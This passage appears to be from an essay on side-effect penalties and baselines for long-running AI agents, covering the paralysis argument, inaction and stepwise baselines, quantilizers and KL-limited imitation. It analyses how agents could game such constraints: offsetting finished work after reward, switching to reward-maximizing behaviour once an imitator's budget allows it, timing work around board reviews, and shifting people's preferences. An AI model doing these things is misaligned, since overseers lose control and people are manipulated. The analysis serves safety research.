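Even with a good model, the necessary evidence may be missing, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. If a trial finds 50 per cent survival without a drug and 80 per cent with it, the share of patients who die with the drug but would have lived without it could be anything from 0 to 20 per cent. Treatments 1 and 2 would produce identical trial results. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) contrasts this counterfactual harm with "interventionist" harm, which compares utility across a whole population and doesn't require both outcomes for each person. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm'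 in personalized medicine"* (2024) argues that the two approaches always agree about whether there is harm if they use the same information, so counterfactual reasoning is never strictly necessary.

The choice between counting individual victims and comparing averages matters much more when an act affects millions of people in ways nobody can trace.

### The Paralysis Argument

MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, claim that nearly every act leads indirectly to harm. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, which can change when one of them conceives a child and so who is born. That person will affect other people for a lifetime, and so will their descendants. The average American motorist has three or four accidents, and about three accidents in 1,000 are fatal, so roughly one new motorist in a hundred will be in a fatal accident.

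The argument is aimed at people who think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Its steps, adapted from Southan's *Summary*, are:

1. Doing harm is worse than allowing an equal harm.
2. The reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason to provide an equal benefit.
3. There is no stronger reason to provide a benefit than to let it happen.
4. Everyday acts cause vast numbers of later harms and benefits, which matter far more than the immediate effects.
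5. Nobody has reason to expect these benefits to greatly exceed the harms.
6. Someone who keeps still merely allows what happens later.
7. So people should do as little as possible.

Suppose a trip to the shop causes 1,000 early deaths and prevents another 1,000, and a death that someone causes counts twice as much as one they allow or prevent. The trip scores $-2{,}000 + 1{,}000 = -1{,}000$, and the benefit of the shopping can't make up for that. If the shopper stays at home, just as many people may die early and just as many may avoid an early death, but the shopper only allows these outcomes, so the score is $-1{,}000 + 1{,}000 = 0$.

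MacAskill and Mogensen consider the conclusion absurd and use it to argue that something in the usual view has to go.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is that effects nobody could foresee don't count. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that it is hard to say what "foresee" means. It can't mean "know for certain", since that would permit reckless risks. Nor can it mean that the probability of the effect exceeds some fixed threshold. If the probability that pressing a button would kill one person were just below the threshold, somebody might press it for a modest benefit. But they should surely reconsider if it were equally likely to kill a million people.

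A better reply is that the trip to the shop is as likely to save any given person as to kill them, so it raises nobody's risk. *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (Unruh, 2023) argues that doing harm is no worse than allowing it when the act doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand. The first premise then fails in the cases the argument depends on, while the ordinary objection to running someone over still holds.

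MacAskill and Mogensen had already offered a counterexample to replies of this kind. A town can buy an ambulance whose AI will run over a pedestrian whenever that is necessary to save a greater number of patients on board. Everyone is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance improves everyone's prospects, but buying it still seems wrong. A defender of Unruh's view could point out that the AI will eventually face a particular pedestrian whose risk it is about to raise to near certainty, while the shopper never faces such a moment. This difference seems important, but the defender then has to explain why a later moment should count against a purchase that improved everyone's prospects when the town made it.

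The non-identity problem offers another way to avoid the conclusion. On the counterfactual account, an act can't harm people who would not have existed without it, and eventually that includes everyone. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that it would take hundreds or thousands of years to include everyone. Until then, people who exist only because of the act will also crash into people who would have existed anyway.

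Other people's choices also come between the shopper and a distant accident, but that doesn't always remove responsibility. Someone who sells weapons to a brutal dictator shares responsibility for the killings, even if a competitor would have made the sale.

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer to avoid paralysis by doing enormous good. In the example above, an act that causes 1,000 deaths is acceptable if it prevents more than 2,000. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and Altruistic Longtermism* likewise notes that, on this view, killing one person to save three is wrong but killing one to save billions is not. People could therefore act if they devoted their lives to improving the very long-term future, for example by making human extinction less likely. This is extremely demanding, and even a trip to buy milk would be permitted only if it served that purpose.

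### Would a penalty paralyse an agent?

Penalising an agent only for departing from inaction builds in some of these premises. The agent receives no penalty for harms it allows, which is a stronger version of the first premise. If the penalty counts only losses, benefits can't make up for harms. If it also counts gains, as in attainable utility preservation, the agent scores worse for providing a benefit than for letting it happen, which goes further than the third premise.

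With an inaction baseline, doing nothing never incurs a penalty, so the sixth premise becomes a matter of definition. MacAskill and Mogensen discuss a case where this is clearly wrong. An earthquake throws you on top of someone, who will suffocate unless you move. Lying still seems much more like killing them than letting them die, but a robot with an inaction baseline could lie there without any penalty.

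Whether the agent is paralysed depends on how it handles unpredictable effects. Suppose a million people now alive each have a 1 per cent chance of dying in an accident later in life, and a robot's trip to the shop leaves that chance unchanged but completely reshuffles who dies. On average, $1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 = 9{,}900$ people die who would have lived if the robot had stayed at home, and another 9,900 live who would have died.

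A penalty that compares each person's chances is 0, so the robot can go. If staying at home is the default action, Richens and colleagues' definition gives the trip an expected harm of 9,900 deaths. The expected benefit is equal, so expected utility doesn't change, but the harm penalty still lowers the robot's score by $9{,}900\lambda$. Even if $\lambda$ is 0.001, the penalty is equivalent to about ten deaths, so the robot stays at home.

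The designer can avoid this by comparing prospects, as Armstrong and Levinstein did with the voter's breakfast and as Unruh suggests for people. But an agent penalized for worsening prospects would also have no reason to refuse to buy the ambulance.

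## Which comparisons still make sense for an agent that never stops?

An agent that runs a hospital's power supply may work for decades without a last task, and its goals, abilities and surroundings change as it works. Designers usually divide an agent's work into episodes, which have a beginning and an end, but such an open-ended agent has none. An episode provides a starting state to compare with, a period short enough to simulate what would have happened without the agent, and a final moment at which to add up the damage. The conveyor-belt test, for example, lasted only 20 steps. Krakovna and colleagues justified their penalty by the tasks people might want done later, but they simplified the future to a single further task.

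### The starting point recedes

On the agent's first day, the starting state describes fairly well what people want to keep. Twenty years later, the hospital has new wards, machines and patients, and nobody could or would want to bring back the old ones.

The effect of a starting-state baseline then depends on the deviation measure. If the measure considers only whether the agent can return to the start, the penalty is at its maximum whatever the agent does. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a post on DeepMind's safety research blog, notes that in the Sushi test such a penalty works like a penalty for moving. In a short test, this gives the agent a reason to finish quickly. An agent that never finishes receives the same penalty under every plan, so the penalty has no effect. If the measure instead grows with every difference from the start, the agent gains by reversing changes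 that people made years ago and have built on since.

The agent's understanding of the world changes too. Naiff and Goel warn that a measure of impact may match human judgement under one model of the world and stop matching it once the agent refines that model. Similarly, someone who loses their religious faith no longer considers private blasphemy momentous. Lindner and colleagues add that an advanced system may benefit from changing the features it uses to describe the world, which would leave designers with no control over how coarse the description is. After enough such changes, the agent may be unable to interpret its own record of the starting state.

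The inaction baseline changes along with the world, but the agent has to estimate an ever longer history of what would have happened without it. If the agent acts once a second, that history is about 31.5 million steps long after a year for Krakovna and colleagues' reference agent. More computing power wouldn't solve the problem, because no observation can reveal whether the hospital would have hired more engineers, bought a rival system or closed without the agent.

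In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, the agents learned the effects of doing nothing from the times when they had done nothing. Where they had no such experience, they assumed the world would stay as it was. The hospital's agent can't cut the power to find out what happens, and the wards would certainly not stay as they were if it did.

Even if the agent could perfectly estimate what would happen without it, a penalty that counts only losses compared with that estimate would protect fragile things less every year. Suppose a household vase has a 1 per cent chance of breaking each year without the agent. The chance that it is still whole is 37 per cent after 100 years and 5 per cent after 300. If the vase outlasts those odds and the agent breaks it after 300 years, the penalty is a twentieth of what it would have been on the first day.

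### When people depend on the agent

The stepwise inaction baseline compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing at that step, which avoids comparisons with the distant past. But it works well only if doing nothing is harmless. For an agent driving a car, doing nothing is dangerous from the start. For other agents it can become dangerous as people come to rely on them, even if the agents themselves don't change. Suppose a hospital uses an agent and, in the first year, keeps engineers ready to take over if it stops. Once the agent has proved reliable, the hospital no longer trains replacements, the engineers retire, and eventually a day without the agent would kill patients.

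Suppose 100 patients would die if the agent stopped working, and it could save electricity by closing a ward, which would kill ten of them. The agent's baseline is a simulation of doing nothing from now on, in which nobody survives, so every patient it keeps alive counts as a gain. If the penalty counts only losses, closing the ward incurs no penalty, because 90 more people survive than in the baseline. If it also counts gains, closing the ward is a deviation of 90 lives and keeping everyone alive is a deviation of 100, so the agent is penalised more for the better plan. In both versions, stopping work altogether incurs no penalty.

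The two older baselines do somewhat better here. The hospital had working power when the agent started, and it would have kept its engineers if the agent had never acted, so cutting the power counts as a loss under both. But both protect people only up to the baseline level. If the agent's work has allowed the hospital to keep 100 patients alive instead of 60, letting 40 die only returns the number to the baseline, so it doesn't count as a loss.

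### Small losses that build up

The stepwise baseline can also miss slow damage. The following example is not from the literature. An agent farms a field under attainable utility preservation (AUP), and all its extra goals depend on the soil. Each harvest earns 0.01 and removes 1 per cent of the remaining soil, which lowers the attainable utility of every extra goal by 1 per cent. If $Q$ is the total attainable utility that is left and $\lambda$ is 0.67, the penalty for a harvest is

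$$0.67 \times \frac{0.01\,Q}{Q} = 0.0067.$$

The agent gains 0.0033, so it harvests again. The next comparison starts from the remaining soil, and the scale has shrunk in proportion, so the penalty is still 0.0067. After 500 harvests, only $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7 per cent, of the attainable utility remains.

By then the agent has incurred penalties of 3.35, five times the penalty for ruining everything in a single action. The total penalty is therefore large enough, but the agent makes the same choice at every step however much soil has already gone. A $\lambda$ above 1 would stop this agent, but if each harvest earned 0.02, $\lambda$ would have to be above 2. Dividing by the original attainable utility would make the problem worse, because the penalty would shrink as the soil disappeared.

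An obvious fix is a cumulative budget. If the owner allows the agent to remove at most 20 per cent of the original soil, it has to stop after 22 harvests. Whether this is a good rule depends on whether the budget recovers with the soil. If it doesn't, the agent can never farm again, however rich the soil becomes. Any agent that uses something up at a steady rate will eventually exhaust a fixed lifetime budget.

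If repairs restore the budget, the agent has a reason to rebuild the soil, which is what the owner wants. But if the budget covers every kind of change, the agent can also restore it by undoing something good, so both offsetting and interference return. It could let the water back into a cellar it had drained, or cut down an orchard that somebody else had planted. A budget that covers only soil avoids this, but somebody has to think of the soil and write the rule.

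Discounting can also make a cumulative penalty useless. Naiff and Goel describe a proposal that penalises the agent at each step for the change in its distance $d_t$ from the baseline. Over $T$ steps, nearly all the terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left(\gamma\, d_{t+1} - d_t\right) = \gamma^T d_T - d_0.$$

Since $d_0$ is 0 when the agent starts from the baseline, the total depends only on the final state. This makes sense for a cook who makes a mess and cleans up before leaving. But if $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the end is 1,000 steps away, a final deviation of 1 adds only 0.00004 to the total. If there is no last step and the distance is bounded, the total goes to 0 and doesn't affect which plan the agent prefers.

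Losses can build up across agents as well as over time. Suppose 80 agents each take 1 per cent of a river's flow, leaving 20 per cent, and the fish need at least half. If any one agent had done nothing, the river would be at 21 per cent and the fish would still have died, so judged against its own inaction baseline, no agent caused the deaths. Designers could instead compare the outcome with a world in which none of the 80 acted. Someone would then have to divide the blame, and if every agent were penalised for the whole loss, each would have a reason to stop the others from drawing water. The effects of any agents that an agent delegates work to must also count as its own, or it could escape every limit by delegating.

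### When people's preferences change

People's values change over decades, and the agent may be one of the reasons. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by giving a person a different reward function for each state of mind. The paper defines influence against an inaction baseline, so an agent influences someone if the person's reward function develops differently than it would have if the agent had done nothing.

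In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at 100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it has at least three steps. Carroll and colleagues also proved a more general result for a simple class of cases in which the person's preferences can change only once. If the average reward after the change can be higher than the best average without it, a system with a long enough horizon will bring the change about. Even a very slow change may therefore be worthwhile for an agent that never stops.

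A long horizon can also discourage bad influence. Clickbait gets more clicks today but makes people trust the system less later, and only a system that looks ahead takes this into account.

Judging everything by the preferences people had at the start removes the system's reward for converting Bob, but it can lock those preferences in. If Bob already believes the theories when the system starts, the system will keep him a believer and reconvert him if he changes his mind. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. A system that serves his original ambition will make him a poet and keep him one even after he comes to hate it.

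Carroll and colleagues also consider judging each moment by the preferences people would have had without the system. This allows people to change their minds in the ordinary way, but it gives the system no credit for helping them become wiser than they would have been, which is part of a tutor's or therapist's job. The comparison also requires knowing what people would have wanted after decades without the system, which is at least as hard to estimate as the state of the hospital.

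A comparison of eight rules of this kind found that each either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. One of the cautious rules accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction according to every reward function the person could come to have. In Bob's case, only inaction passes. But this rule is cautious only where inaction is safe. If patients would die without the agent, almost any policy would pass, because they would prefer it to inaction whatever else they came to value.

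We can't tell from the numbers alone which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable. For example, Bob's ratings could equally describe someone who dreads exercise until they take it up.

### Staying close to what people would do

A designer can compare the agent's conduct with human conduct instead of comparing states of the world. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal and picks at random from the top few per cent. If it picks from the top 10 per cent, it is at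 most ten times as likely as the person to take any particular action, so its expected harm is at most ten times that of leaving the choice to the person.

Taylor also showed that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Repetition can weaken the guarantee. For example, if a disaster requires six steps in a row and a person takes each of them one time in ten, a person causes it once in a million attempts. A quantilizer that chooses among whole six-step plans causes it at most once in 100,000 attempts, a tenfold increase. If it instead chooses one step at a time and each dangerous step ranks first, it takes all six every time. An agent that never stops can't choose its whole plan in advance, so it has to choose in stages, and the tenfold increases multiply.

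Krakovna and colleagues add that a quantilizer still takes harmful actions some of the time. If each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing irreparable harm, an agent has about a 63 per cent chance of doing such harm at least once in 10,000 decisions.

*When to use quantilization* sets out conditions under which quantilization may work better than imitating people. Doing slightly better than the human demonstrator must be enough. People must have expressed everything important in either the objective or their demonstrations, and the agent must not reduce how often enormous unseen benefits occur. For a fully general, autonomous task, the post favours imitation, because any action could have vast distant effects. But an agent that only imitates can work faster than people but no better, which limits what it can contribute.

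### The weakness of an imitation

Designers can't look up what a person would do in every situation, so they usually train an imitator, a model that predicts it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, studied an agent that is kept close to an imitator and treats its whole lifetime as one long episode. The designers limit the agent's total departure from the imitator's behaviour. They measure this departure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is roughly how much evidence the actions would give that the agent, and not the imitator, was choosing them.

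Cohen and colleagues proved that such a budget may restrain the agent very little in new situations. A careful imitator gives some weight to every hypothesis it can't rule out. Suppose one hypothesis is that people always act decently, and another is that they do so until some event that has never happened, then do whatever earns the agent the most reward. Both fit everything the imitator has seen. If the second takes 20 more bits to write as a computer program, the imitator still gives it about a millionth of the weight of the first. Once the event occurs, the agent can do whatever earns it the most reward. The switch uses about 20 bits of its budget, and continuing uses very little more, because the imitator now predicts this behaviour.

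More human examples barely help. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows extraordinarily slowly, so something simple and new is nearly always still to come, and an agent that never stops can wait for it.

The researchers also tested part of the argument on a language model. An agent played a teacher and was rewarded according to how positive a student's replies were. The open model Mixtral played the student and also served as the imitator. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and the agent learned to say nothing so that the student would say nothing either. It used most of its budget in the first few replies, after which staying silent used little more. The smaller of the two budgets allowed behaviour that the imitator would produce about once in 22,000 conversations, and the researchers thought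 real teachers would be silent like this even more rarely. Making conversations longer without raising the total budget didn't make silence less frequent, and under the larger budget it made silence more frequent.

Any budget for an endless task has a problem. A fixed allowance per step adds up to an unlimited total. Fixing the total instead can still allow one switch to bad behaviour that then lasts forever.

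Cohen and colleagues recommend a more pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis assigns to it, so if one such hypothesis implies that people would never do something, the agent can't do it. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. With high probability, this restrains the agent at least as much as exact knowledge of how people behave would. The chance of asking for help falls to zero over time. But nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation, and staying close to people may prevent the agent from doing much better than they do.

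Relying on the agent creates another problem, which better imitation wouldn't solve. If it runs the power supply for 30 years, there may be no engineers left for it to imitate or consult. The last examples of human work will involve machines the hospital no longer has. The comparison also assumes that ordinary human conduct is good enough, but people already wear out soil and overfish seas.

### A baseline that people renew

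Krakovna, writing as Vika, proposed restarting the inaction baseline after each reward. This works only if rewards are rare, and an open-ended agent may earn them all the time. People could instead decide when to restart the baseline. For example, the hospital's board could meet once a year to inspect what has changed, accept some of it as part of the new baseline and tell the agent to repair the rest.

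The board could also replace the no-op with an orderly handover to named engineers, and rehearse it every year. In the earlier example, everyone survives a handover, so closing the ward now counts as a loss of ten lives. This is an improvement, but the hospital has to keep paying engineers it rarely needs.

Between meetings, the agent would still have a reason to block other people's changes, unless the board had listed the changes it expected. The agent's own finished work would also count as a deviation until the board accepted it, so the agent would do best to finish each job just before a meeting, or to undo it right after collecting the reward.

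Regular renewal can hide slow losses too. If the board accepts a 5 per cent decline every year because it seems too small to argue about, only 36 per cent is left after 20 years. Keeping the old baselines would help, since a comparison with ten years ago would show a 40 per cent decline. The board would then have to decide which differences from the old baselines still mattered.

The agent may also have influenced the people who renew the baseline. Carroll and colleagues warn that relearning people's preferences at intervals doesn't necessarily prevent lock-in, because once Bob has become a believer, he will ask to stay one. Renewal therefore requires people who have other sources of information, can reach an agreement and can refuse. They also have to meet often enough to prevent serious damage, just as corrections to an agent's objective have to be frequent enough. A hospital board might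 manage this, but it is much harder to say who could agree on a baseline for a language that millions of people gradually change by talking to AI systems.

### A baseline of what people are owed

Under the entitlement account of harm, we could compare what the agent does with what it owes people. If it owes the patients a reliable power supply, cutting the power breaches that obligation, whatever would have happened without the agent. The owner of a rescued vase is entitled to keep it, so the agent has no reason to put it back on the conveyor belt.

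Whether this baseline leads to interference depends on how the designer states the duties. If the agent is penalized whenever anyone lacks something they are owed, it has a reason to police the whole town. If it is penalized only for its own breaches, it can leave other people alone, but it also has no reason to stop a theft it could easily prevent.

Entitlements can prevent slow losses if they limit the total. Suppose the fish in a river need half its flow to survive. A rule that lets every agent take 1 per cent of the flow fails once there are more than 50 agents. A rule that the river must keep half its flow protects the fish by limiting each of 80 agents to an equal share of 0.625 per cent. Somebody has to measure the flow and reduce the shares when an 81st agent arrives.

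This approach depends on institutions that can define people's rights, settle conflicts between those rights and change unjust ones. Property law protects a vase much better than a moor that nobody owns or the interests of people not yet born, and in the past it protected slave owners. The approach also brings back the handwritten lists that an impact penalty was meant to replace. An agent that owes nobody a particular view or a quiet street may destroy either without penalty.

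### Six baselines compared

The table assumes that the agent runs for decades and that people come to depend on it.

| Baseline | Can anyone estimate it? | Avoids interference? | Avoids offsetting? | Counts slow loss? | Survives reliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes, from records | No | No | Yes | Only up to the old level |
| Inaction | Less and less | Only if the estimate is right | No | Yes, apart from losses expected anyway | Only up to the level without the agent |
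| Stepwise inaction | Usually | Mostly | Yes | No | No |
| Human behaviour | While people still do the work | As well as people do | Mostly | No | Partly |
| Renewed by agreement | Yes, if people can inspect the changes | Not fully between reviews | Not between reviews | Only if people keep old baselines | Yes, with a working handover |
| Entitlements | Where the rules are clear | If it covers only the agent's own breaches | Mostly | If the rules limit totals | Yes, if the agent owes continued service |

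The starting-state baseline passed the vase test, but it doesn't always prevent offsetting. If the task is to paint a wall, the painted wall counts as a deviation from the starting state, so the agent can reduce its penalty by stripping the paint after it has earned its reward. This baseline does penalize slow loss, since it compares the soil left after 500 harvests with the original amount, but it also penalizes every welcome change.

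An inaction baseline avoids interference only if the agent correctly estimates what would have happened without it. If the agent wrongly believes that a town would have kept its old market, it has a reason to stop the traders from moving. The stepwise baseline requires a much shorter prediction, though simulating delayed effects makes it longer. It mostly avoids interference because the comparison already includes whatever other people are about to do.

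A human baseline avoids offsetting to the extent that people do, and few people would rescue a vase and then put it back in danger. It still works once people rely on the agent, partly because abandoning a ward full of patients would be a large departure from what a conscientious engineer would do. It doesn't count slow loss, because each harvest may be just what a farmer would have done, and the agent may also harvest far more often than any farmer could.

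If the comparison is based on entitlements, offsetting can still occur when nobody has a claim to the result. An agent that plants trees on unowned land could later cut them down without breaching any duty, though only its goal or another penalty would give it a reason to.

A designer can combine several of these. The hospital's agent could compare ordinary actions with a rehearsed handover, keep to fixed limits on water and fuel, and undergo a yearly review. The handover makes the comparison safe at each step, and the limits and reviews deal with the slow losses that people know to measure. Only the stepwise comparison protects things that nobody measures, so the agent can still wear them away gradually.
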